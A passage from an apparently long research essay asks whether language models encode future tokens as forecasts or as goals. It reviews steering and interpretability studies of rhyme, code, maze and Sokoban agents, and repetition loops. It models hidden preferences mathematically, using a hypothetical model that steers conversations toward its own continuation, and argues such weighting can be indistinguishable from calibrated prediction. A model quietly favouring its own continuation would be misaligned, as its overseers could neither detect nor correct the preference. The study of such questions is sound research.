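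Interventions support this account. Boosting the near-end-of-line features early in the line made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On examples where the models had always rhymed, suppressing these features reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20%.

To look for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes, so the features do affect the final word, which is the forward half of use. They then removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, and had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often in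 both cases. Steering had changed the earlier wording, and in the larger models changed it more than random resampling does, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme more likely.

The carrot couplet gave a similar result in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies two criteria to it. Future-token encoding requires a feature that directly promotes a token the model writes later. Precursor influence requires that suppressing this feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. The paper's informal description of precursor influence is stricter and has the feature influence every token on the way.

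Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of features met both criteria. The features behind "habit" responded to sounds such as "et" and to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab", and they influenced the word only at the last step. The researchers call this improvisation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a plan when given the same prompt, but Gemma's result shows that a model can write a good line without one.

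### Plans in computer code

The same researchers then tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that it solves correctly. They classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvising, and 36 as neither. In one planning case, the task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python has the index 1. Features promoting "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote "1", and failed the task's tests.

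That example is convincing because the comma makes sense only if a sorting rule follows. Another example is not convincing. The task was to compute the n-th tetrahedral number with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the researchers traced the plan for the "2" in that formula back to a feature at the word "find". But "find" is in the prompt's opening instruction, "Write a function to find", which comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, so the activation there can't contain information about them. Suppressing the feature did make the model abandon the formula for a recursive function that failed the tests. The feature meets both criteria, but it isn't a plan for this formula.

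The researchers mention one possible cause. Some features respond to several unrelated things and include a future token among the ten they promote most only by accident. A number like "2" is a likely candidate. The count of 13 planning tasks may therefore be too high. It may also be too low, because the method only considers features that promote the future token itself, and a model could plan to sort by the second element without such a feature.

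### The claim that every model plans

Maar and colleagues reach a much more general conclusion than the other studies. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters up. They used ten families of rhyming words, with 105 first lines for each. When they steered every model from one family toward another, the second line in nearly all models ended on the new rhyme about as often as it ended on the correct rhyme without steering.

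They also measured whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. For example, it would have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the earlier line that ended in "brick". If the line's wording leads toward "trick", the model should write a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. All 23 models matched the rhyme more often than chance. In lines written under steering, the filled-in word belonged to the new rhyme family about as often as it belonged to the original family in unsteered lines.

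This seems to contradict the finding that steered wording in Qwen-3 did not favour the new rhyme, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering while the model chose the last word, so the boosted features may have hidden a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only the wording could favour the rhyme, which makes their test more sensitive.

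The effect of steering with a rhyme vector also has another possible explanation. Words ending in "-ight" include "night", "light" and "bright", which are related in subject as well as sound, so a vector computed from lines that end in them may encode both. If steering with it makes the second line mention darkness and stars, the model may well fill in "night" because of the subject. The result therefore shows that the wording leans toward the rhyme, but not that a plan for the rhyme caused this.

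Maar and colleagues found the same thing in question answering. In all 23 models, steering from "an eye" toward "a heart" before the answer began also shifted the article in the expected direction. This is better evidence of a plan, although a vector for "heart" might raise the score of "a" directly. Hanna and Ameisen addressed this possibility in Qwen-3 by freezing the other features.

### A past cue or a future plan

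The claims "universal from 1 billion parameters" and "only in Gemma-3-27B" are compatible because they concern edits at different places. For each model, Maar and colleagues report the steering position and layer with the largest effect. For rhymes, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test the Gemma 2 family, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

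Steering the last word of the first line is a poor test for planning, because a network that doesn't plan can respond in the same way. Suppose a network writes the second line without regard to the rhyme, then attends back to the last word of the first line and picks a word that sounds like it. If an experimenter edits the representation of "brick" to resemble a word in "-ain", this network will rhyme on "-ain" just as reliably as one that plans. The edit has the same effect as changing the prompt. One of the patches by Ma and Rui does this almost literally, by replacing "dark" with "night" at layer 0, where the vector holds little besides the word itself. The model then wrote a line ending in "light". The circuit in the Qwen-3 models works much like this hypothetical network, which explains why steering the last word succeeds in models that show little backward planning.

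The effect of an edit at the newline is harder to dismiss. The next line doesn't have to rhyme with the newline itself, so if changing the activation there changes the rhyme, the network must have copied the sound to that position and used the copy later. A feature that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma2 9B suggests that this copy serves the coming line. The feature is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after a first line that ends in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not on the newline.

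Still, the content of the copy can't show whether it is a cue or a plan, because in a rhyme both have the same sound. Cases where they differ give better evidence. For example, "light" and "night" both rhyme with a first line ending in "tight", so the cue alone doesn't determine which one the model will use. Maar and colleagues steered the newline toward one word or the other and changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This suggests the larger model can hold something more specific than a sound, though the steering vectors came from a handful of lines written to suggest "night" or "light" and may again carry the subject of those lines.

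Arithmetic separates the two more sharply. In a question like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the cue is 7 and 4 and the target is 3. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B at the question mark toward the answer 1. For the keys question, the model then wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never produced "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed answer. The steering vector must have carried something about the number. However, across all questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in only 9.4% of samples. There were ten such questions, so the keys question alone could account for nearly all of those changes.

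### What a claim of use has to show

The experiments above suggest that showing a model uses an encoded future word requires, among other things, an edit that works somewhere other than the cue. The experimenter also has to check whether the same information is available elsewhere. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma3 27B by blocking attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme properly with both blocked, but with only one blocked it still rhymed and its wording still led up to the rhyme, though slightly less well. Either position is therefore enough to carry the rhyme, so an edit at only one of them can fail even though the model has a plan.

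The words in between have to change so that they suit the new target. A difference alone is not enough, since the steered lines in Qwen-3 differed from the originals without making the new rhyme any easier to reach. Ma and Rui count only the rhymes, and the prompts they list already supply the start of the second line, for example "and hoped that", so their result for Gemma-3-27B covers only the forward half of use. The evidence for the backward half in that model comes from the newline steering by Maar and colleagues, which gave regeneration scores close to those for steering the last word.

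A random baseline tests whether any disturbance of similar size would have the same effect. For each "accountant" example, Hanna and Ameisen picked as many random active features as there were planning features and applied the same interventions to them. Deleting random features sometimes hurt performance, but boosting them never helped, so the boosting result is the stronger of the two. Ma and Rui replaced the last word's activation with zeros or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, and the model almost never produced the target rhyme. A similar baseline for the feature at "find" would show how often suppressing an arbitrary feature that early leads the model to a different program.

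The output also has to stay coherent. Suppressing any feature strongly enough will remove a given word from the text, simply by making the text incoherent. In one programming task, suppressing a feature for an opening bracket made Gemma-2-2B write "the" over and over. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* labels such cases "can't say" and leaves them out of its counts, which seems right, because incoherent text is not evidence for or against a plan.

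Few results pass all of these checks. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promote a specific upcoming word, such as "night", and boosted them in fragments of children's stories. In some cases the story led naturally to the word, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording before it. They used a Claude model to judge coherence, and it agreed with their own ratings on 80 of 100 examples. Most of the disagreements were incoherent passages that Claude had accepted, so a study that relied only on such a judge would probably overestimate planning.

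## Target or forecast

Passing all of these checks would not settle whether the target condition is met, because a network that only predicts text can meet both the encoding and use conditions.

### A predictor that uses its forecast

Let c be the text so far, x the next token, and s a future state of the text, such as the word at the end of the line, or whether a character will still be speaking ten replies later. If exactly one of the possible states will come about, the probability of the next token splits up by state:

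p(x|c) = Σₛ p(x,s|c) = Σₛ p(s|c) · p(x|s,c)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all possible states. The factor p(s|c) is the forecast, the probability of each future state s given the text so far. The factor p(x|s,c) is the probability of the token x among the continuations that reach s.

This identity holds for any text, and a network could compute the left side without representing s. But a network that computes its prediction from the two factors has to encode s before the text reaches s, which satisfies the encoding condition. If an experimenter changes the encoded forecast, the next token shifts towards one that suits the new forecast, which satisfies the use condition, including its backward half. The calculation includes no preference for one state over another.

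Take a conversation in which a character's reply will keep the exchange going with probability 0.3 and end it with probability 0.7. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the replies that keep an exchange going contain a question, and a tenth of those that end it. The probability of a question is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If an experimenter raised the encoded probability of continuing from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of a question would rise to 0.46. This would show that the network represents the character's continued presence and that this representation makes the character ask questions. By construction, the network has only a forecast, even though the result looks like self-continuation.

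Real networks seem to compute something like this sum when they choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the position where a model picks the article to the activations at the next position, where it picks the following word. In the late layers, the map's top five predictions included the following word about 90% of the time.

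Kim and Lee also needed a direction for "begins with a vowel sound", so they trained a classifier on the vectors that represent the words in the model's vocabulary. The training set contained only words whose spelling matches their sound, yet it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". They then carried this direction back through the map to the article's position and set the activation's value along it to the average for the other article. At the best layers, the models switched articles in 84 to 90% of cases.

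These models are smaller than the only Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen found reliable on "an", but Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Their result therefore covers only how the models make correct choices and doesn't measure how often they make them. Kim and Lee also caution that the fitted map is an auxiliary tool and doesn't identify the exact computation.

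The choice of article follows from the forecast, so nothing here suggests that the models favour words that begin with a vowel. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* defines planning without requiring a preference, so a forecast that shapes enough of the wording counts as a plan. That is a reasonable use of the word "plan", but a target also requires a preference.

### Adding a preference

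To give the forecaster a preference, multiply each state's probability by a weight w(s) and rescale so that the results add up to one:

q(s|c) = w(s) · p(s|c) / Σₛ′ w(s′) · p(s′|c)

q(x|c) = Σₛ q(s|c) · p(x|s,c)

With equal weights, q is the same as p. In the conversation, if continuing has a weight of 4 and ending has a weight of 1, the products are 1.2 and 0.7, which rescale to about 0.63 and 0.37. The probability of a question becomes 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.35, up from 0.22. The extra questions arise because this process selects for continuing.

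When the network writes the text, the preference can't be detected as a prediction error, even though the encoded 0.63 is more than double the original 0.3. If the program draws a question, the probability of continuing in the unweighted process rises from 0.3 to 0.15/0.22, about 0.68. Applying the weights to that number gives 0.90, and so does updating the weighted forecast of 0.63 on the same question. The two results always agree because the update multiplies each state's probability by p(x|s,c), the preference multiplies it by w(s), and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the network writes all of the text, the character continues in 63% of runs, so the weighted process is a perfectly calibrated predictor of its own text.

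A snapshot of the network therefore shows only q, in which the forecast p and the weight w are multiplied together. A q of 0.63 could be a plain forecast, a forecast of 0.3 with weights of 4 to 1 in favour of continuing, or a forecast of 0.9 with weights of about 5 to 1 against it. To recover w, an experimenter needs to get p from a reference distribution outside the snapshot.

The answer depends partly on the choice of reference. An assistant that asks a question in 35% of its replies may seem to have a strong preference for continuing the conversation when compared with human conversations, and none when compared with other assistants. The model before fine-tuning is another natural reference, because whatever fine-tuning added then counts as weight.

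Sampling settings can also produce what looks like a preference. Sampling at temperature 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each token's probability and rescaling. If asking a question depended on a single token with a probability of 0.22, the program would draw that token only about 7% of the time. Compared with a reference at temperature 1, the character would seem to avoid questions, even though the network was the same.

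The hardest case is one where the preference may belong to the character. Suppose the training data contains many lonely speakers who keep people talking, and the text so far suggests that this speaker is one of them. An accurate forecast for a lonely speaker may already be 0.63. The preference is then part of the character, and the network predicts it as it would predict Captain Ahab's next order. We can't tell from that one character whether the network is forecasting a lonely speaker or adding weight to an ordinary one, because both give the same q. If the weight belongs to the network, it should show up with other characters as well.

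### Reward as a source of weights

Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, have used the same construction for two decades under the name "control as inference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to work by Todorov, Ziebart and Kappen between 2006 and 2011, and presents it as a way to turn choosing the best actions into a question about probabilities.

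*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) sets out the method. Each time step gets an extra yes-or-no variable O, which stands for that step being optimal, and the probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward at that step. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes this as a mathematical trick that makes the log-probability of being optimal equal to the reward. The next move is to ask which sequences of states and actions are probable given that every step was optimal:

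p(τ | O = 1 at every step) ∝ p(τ) · exp(total reward along τ)

Here τ is a whole sequence, and ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor is how likely the sequence is under the ordinary dynamics, and the second is the weight. Weights of 4 to 1 correspond to a reward difference of ln 4, about 1.4. In this notation, acting on a preference and forecasting what happens given that things turn out well are the same calculation.

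The equivalence has a limit that matters for conversations. The survey notes that exact inference changes the agent's actions and also biases the predicted behaviour of the environment toward favourable outcomes. For example, given that someone ends the day rich, the lottery ticket in their pocket probably won, but that is no reason to buy a ticket. In a conversation with a person, the network writes the character's replies but not the user's. If the weights applied to the whole exchange, the network would overestimate how often the user writes back, and its forecast of 0.63 would be too high. This error is measurable, but its absence proves little, since a network could weight only its own tokens. When two copies of a model talk to each other, as in Anthropic's experiment, both sides could follow the same weights, so the error need not appear.

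### Which side gives way

Philosophers can distinguish expectation from desire without using probabilities. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes butter, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's record is supposed to match what the man buys, while what the man buys is supposed to match his shopping list.

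Michael Smith turned the direction-of-fit metaphor into a causal claim, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes and criticises. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive such a perception and move its holder to make p true. In generated text, a forecast changes to fit what has been written, whereas a target affects what is written next. If someone inserts a farewell into the middle of the character's reply, a forecast that the conversation will continue should weaken, and the next words should go along with the goodbye. A target of continuing the conversation should persist, and the next words should reopen it.

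Sobel and Copp doubt that this difference can define belief and desire. Some beliefs are stubborn, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which no appearance will dislodge. Some desires give way easily, as with a fan who roots for the San Francisco 49ers only while they are winning. They also argue that the account is circular, because contrary evidence reliably drives out a belief only if the person believes the evidence, so the account relies on the notion of belief it was supposed to explain. If a mere appearance counts as evidence instead, the account fails, because an experienced driver who sees a mirage of puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry.

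The circularity matters less for a network, because an experimenter isn't trying to define belief and can specify the contrary evidence as a string of inserted tokens. The counterexamples still apply to networks. After thirteen lines of a sonnet, a good forecaster will expect a fourteenth however odd the thirteenth was, but that expectation isn't a target. Conversely, a network might drop its plan to end a line on "rabbit" as soon as an earlier word no longer suits it, and "rabbit" could still have been a target until then.

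The weighted process shows why persistence is a matter of degree. Suppose the inserted farewell is nine times as likely in replies that end the exchange as in replies that keep it going. The unweighted forecast of continuing falls from 0.3 to about 0.05, and the weighted one falls from 0.63 to 0.16. The weighted odds are four times the unweighted odds both before and after the farewell. Unless the weight on continuing is very large, the farewell still lowers the weighted forecast noticeably. Inserting contrary text is therefore a useful test, but its results need to be compared with a reference.

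### A forecaster that writes its own text

Anscombe's story depends on the shopper ignoring the detective. If the shopper bought whatever the detective wrote down, the record would never be wrong, and an observer could not tell from the purchases whether the paper was a record or a shopping list.

Text generation has a similar loop. An encoded expectation that the line will end in "rabbit" raises the probability of words that suit "rabbit", and those words make "rabbit" more likely. The expectation therefore works like the shopping list. In pretraining, the same network's forecasts work like the detective's record, because the training procedure adjusts the network whenever its forecast fits the existing text badly.

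The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that many simple representations both describe and direct. A honeybee's dance indicates where the nectar is and also directs other bees to fly there, and Millikan saw no need to posit a separate belief and desire in the bees that follow it. An encoded future word could work the same way. In that case, there may be no answer to whether a single activation is a forecast or a target, and the target condition has to apply to the larger process.

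Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, goes further and treats goals as a kind of prediction. In this theory, an organism's preferences are part of its model of the world, not a separate list of things it wants. They are prior probabilities for the states it will find itself in, and it acts to make those predictions come true. A person's body "predicts" a temperature near 37 degrees, and shivers or sweats to reduce the mismatch when its temperature drifts. In the notation above, such an organism has q as its forecast from the start, with no separate p and w.

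If that is right about language models, looking for a site in the network that holds the preference is a mistake. But the theory still needs a distinction between targets and forecasts. A prediction of 37 degrees can make the body act only if it persists despite a sensation of 36, so the theory has to explain why some predictions change with the evidence and others don't. The target condition can also be stated as a comparison between q and some p, since an encoded future state is a target to the extent that its probability is higher than the evidence in the text accounts for.

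### What next-token training rewards

The standard pretraining loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which means the weight w(s) is 1 for every state. A pretrained network could still depart from this by mistake, or portray a character who has preferences, but the objective does not train the network to prefer one future over another. It may still train the network to prepare for the future.

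*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something at one position that is useless there but helps at a later one. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful later as well. Ordinary training allows pre-caching because it uses the error at a later position to correct the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without those corrections, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it was than one trained normally.

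The first experiment used a task that demands pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer received a random number and had to output either that number or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, but computing all ten sines when the sum is needed is too much work for one layer. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model reached an error of 0.003, while the myopic model stayed at 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes found the sine in the ordinary model's activations one step before any later position needed it.

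The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not look at earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier context, even though its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the next token, using the ordinary model's earlier activations as fixed inputs. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens did very little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

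The gap grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so they are not a clean comparison of the two kinds of training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the trend suggests that the small gap in GPT-2 is a poor guide to the gap in large models. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the tradeoff directly in models that learn to predict several tokens ahead. It defines an anticipation cost, the loss in next-token prediction divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens, and reports that at the scale it tests, increasing anticipation eventually harms next-token prediction.

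Breadcrumbs explain how a probe can find information about the future in a network that computes nothing specifically for later tokens. Pre-caching is closer to ordinary planning, since the network computes something now that it will need later. But because the later tokens in pretraining are fixed, pre-caching can only make the forecast more accurate or easier to compute. Even abundant pre-caching would therefore not be evidence of a target.

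### Several futures at once

A planner usually compares alternatives before committing to one, so evidence that a network represents several futures might seem to favour a target. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for such evidence in small transformers that they trained themselves. They compressed large blocks of activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between the codes for two blocks, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

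I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) · log[ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first asked how far ahead the activations on the prompt carry information about the model's later decisions. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the amount of information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a path-finding task, where the prompt lists the connections in a network and the model must write a route from start to goal, it stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers liken this to working backwards from the goal, though they also suggest that the later node may be less uncertain.

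They then gave the models path-finding problems with two correct routes and one decoy that doesn't overlap with them. For the problems a model solved, they compared how much information the prompt activations carried about the correct route it didn't take and about the decoy. On short routes, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy in models with ordinary next-token training, and 6.3 times as much in models trained to predict several tokens at once. On long routes, the ratios fell to 1.45 and 1.82.

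Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. It resembles a planner that keeps more than one route available, but a forecaster should show it too. If the training data contains both correct routes about equally often, p(s|c) is about a half for each and close to zero for the decoy, and a network that encodes this forecast will encode the route it doesn't take. The study also has no interventions, so it doesn't show that the unused route affected anything the model wrote. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

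The two candidate endings in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, "rabbit" and "habit", can also be read in two ways. They could be a shortlist from which the network selects an ending. Or they could be the terms of the sum, where each feature's activity represents p(s|c), and "like" becomes more probable because lines that end in "rabbit" often contain a comparison. On the second reading, the network never selects an ending. Once "like" is in the text, it raises the probability of "rabbit", just as a question raised the probability of continuing from 0.3 to 0.68, and the probability concentrates on one ending as the line's words accumulate.

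The interventions fit both readings. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and the line ended in "habit", they in effect set w(rabbit) to zero and let the remaining probability go to the runner-up. When they injected "green", they gave it a very large weight. Steering imposes a preference from outside. The network's response shows that it uses the encoded state, but not how much weight it gives that state without intervention.

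### Networks that learn from reward

It is clearer where a target would come from in networks that learn by reinforcement, because training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. Three distances in the maze, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to it and to the corner split, predicted the network's choice with 82% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time.

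About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the splitting point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They also set a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, and the network often walked to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. This is close to the vase-moving robot with its memory registers, but the edits gave only partial control. Spots far from the route to the top right corner were hard to target. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

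Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the label is debatable in terms of direction of fit. The channels encode where the cheese is now, and editing them resembles giving someone false information about its location. The tendency to go to the cheese lies in the rest of the network, which the edit doesn't change. The maze network therefore has a target in a fairly strong sense, but the activation that redirects it is closer to a belief. An experimenter who finds a similar representation in a language model could also mistake something closer to a belief for a goal.

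Agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box stuck for good, encode something closer to a future state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of its rules. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares.

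To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they used random vectors of similar size. For edits to a box's route, the success rates were 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32% for random vectors. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later explained much of how the same kind of agent represents its future moves and builds its plan.

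Bush and colleagues describe the encoded routes as predictions of the agent's own future behaviour, so it is still unclear whether the routes are forecasts or targets. A route that the agent predicts it will take would look the same when decoded as one it has decided to take. The way the routes change is better evidence that they are targets. In some levels, the agent first encodes an obvious route that won't work and then replaces it with a longer one that does. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the encoded routes became more accurate. This suggests that the agent revises its routes according to whether they solve the puzzle, which is what training rewarded. The examples of revision are qualitative, but they provide evidence of selection that a readable route alone does not.

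Developers also train language models with rewards after pretraining. If that training penalises departures from the pretrained model, its theoretical optimum is the weighted process, with the pretrained model as p and the exponential of a scaled reward as w. A reward that happened to favour longer conversations would then put weight on continuing. In practice, the same reward could just make the model more likely to write a question after almost any text. The character might then ask as many questions as the one with weights of 4 to 1, even though nothing in the activations represents the conversation continuing.

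## What an attractor leaves in the activations

A process can keep ending up in one state without representing it, and two states are enough to show how. At each step, a process in state A moves to state B with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. A process in B moves back to A with probability 0.02. Over a long run, moves from A to B and moves from B to A must be about equally frequent, which fixes the share of time in B at

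0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.83

If the process starts in A, it has a 0.60 chance of being in B after ten steps and a 0.77 chance after twenty. If A stands for ordinary conversation and B for talk of cosmic unity, a reader of the transcripts would see most conversations end up in B wherever they began, and return there after a disturbance.

The rule for A is a single number, 0.1, which doesn't depend on how long B lasts. Raising the chance of leaving B from 0.02 to 0.5 cuts B's long-run share from 83% to 17%, but a process in A behaves exactly as before. If anything in A represented future time in B, this change should show up in A. The 83% follows from both probabilities and isn't contained in either state.

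Strictly speaking, B is metastable, in Farid's sense, rather than an attractor. A process stays there for 50 steps on average but always leaves eventually, whereas a true attractor has a leaving probability of zero. Most "attractors" in sampled text are also metastable, because plain sampling at any temperature above zero gives every token some chance.

State A contains no trace of B, but the current state does carry information about later ones. A process in B has a 0.88 chance of being in B ten steps later, compared with 0.60 for a process in A. A probe that reads the current state therefore predicts the later one better than a guess would. Forcing the process from A into B also makes it more likely to be in B later. Even this chain, which has no goal and no forecast, partly meets the encoding condition and the forward half of the use condition.

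### Repetition loops

Repetition loops are the attractors that researchers have studied most closely inside networks. Suppose the text is in a loop and the next token of the loop has the highest score. Each rival token y is behind it by some gap Δ(y). Farid derives the chance of leaving the loop at that step from the softmax:

S / (1 + S), where S = Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)

The sum runs over all rivals. With a single rival 3.9 behind and a temperature of 1, the chance is 0.02, the same as for state B. At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 0.0004. Each completed cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the text, which widens the gap until it levels off. After that, the text will eventually leave the loop, though the expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Such a loop can be a true cycle only at a temperature of zero. In one of Farid's runs, GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.55 entered two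 loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both.

Attention heads that copy earlier patterns widen the gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the basic circuit with the sequence ABCAB, which the network should continue with C. One head writes information about the previous token onto each position, so the position of C carries information about B. When the network reaches the second B, another head, called an induction head, searches the earlier positions for that information, finds C and raises C's score as the next token. In a small model without MLPs, removing the induction heads impairs the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. In larger models the mechanism is more complex.

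Once a text has repeated a phrase a few times, these heads have an earlier match at every position. They encode past text, and can keep the loop going for a thousand tokens without anything in the network representing that it will last that long.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests this by disabling parts of models as they process prompts that contain ten examples of a pattern. Disabling selected MLP neurons that respond to repetition reduced the models' recall of the pattern by 40 to 68%. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads reduced it by 50 to 77%, and disabling both reduced it by more than 90%. The paper suggests a cascade, in which the heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons. The results fit two partly separate routes at least as well, because in a strict cascade, disabling both components would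 do no more damage than completely disabling one. Following the pattern is also the correct behavior in this task, so the results are only indirect evidence about runaway loops.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that repetition following natural text and repetition deliberately set up by the prompt come from different mechanisms. Attention heads also contribute differently in the first few repetitions and in later cycles. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two routes into a loop. In one, induction heads outweigh the other heads in the output scores, and the proposed remedy is to scale them down. In the other, which appears very early in training, attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as newlines, and the loop can start without any repeated text. *LoopGuard* (2026) shows that attention narrows during loops onto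 a short, repetitive stretch at the end of the text, and tries to break the loop by editing the stored vectors that attention reads. In each of these accounts, the heads read positions that the model has already processed.

### Recognising a loop from inside

The survey also reports that researchers used an auxiliary model, much like the transcoders described earlier, to find features that respond to repetition itself. Unlike a copying head, which carries a particular earlier token, these features mark the text as repetitive.

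Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, show that a model's activations can clearly indicate when its text is looping. They tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering, on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped most often, on 62% of the problems. Duan and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of two models to separate looping text from normal text, and even a linear one was right more than 99% of the time. The similarity between activations for the same token in successive cycles also rose to nearly 1.

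Anyone reading the text could also tell which passages repeat, so an accuracy of 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Duan and colleagues found a more interesting signal that appears earlier. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and followed the text from cluster to cluster. The text began to circle among the same few clusters well before its wording repeated. They also found a surge of tokens such as "But" and "Wait" just before the loops, and built a detector for the shift in hidden states that accompanies this surge.

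Such an alarm lets an outside observer predict the loop from the activations before the text repeats word for word, but this doesn't establish that the encoding condition is met. By then, the model is already writing sentences that mean much the same thing in different words, and the activations reflect this. A doctor can similarly predict a rash from a fever, though the fever doesn't represent the rash. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show that changing the early signal would prevent the loop.

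Farid cites work by Zhang and colleagues, which found that loops appear in the residual stream before they appear in the output. Here too, the early signal might be a forecast or the first stage of the loop.

### Two wordings that alternate

Paraphrase cycles extend over many separate generations, which makes it easier to see what could carry them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, each for 15 rounds. In every round the model received only the paraphrase from the round before. To measure the cycle, they compared each text T(i) with the one two rounds earlier:

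τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

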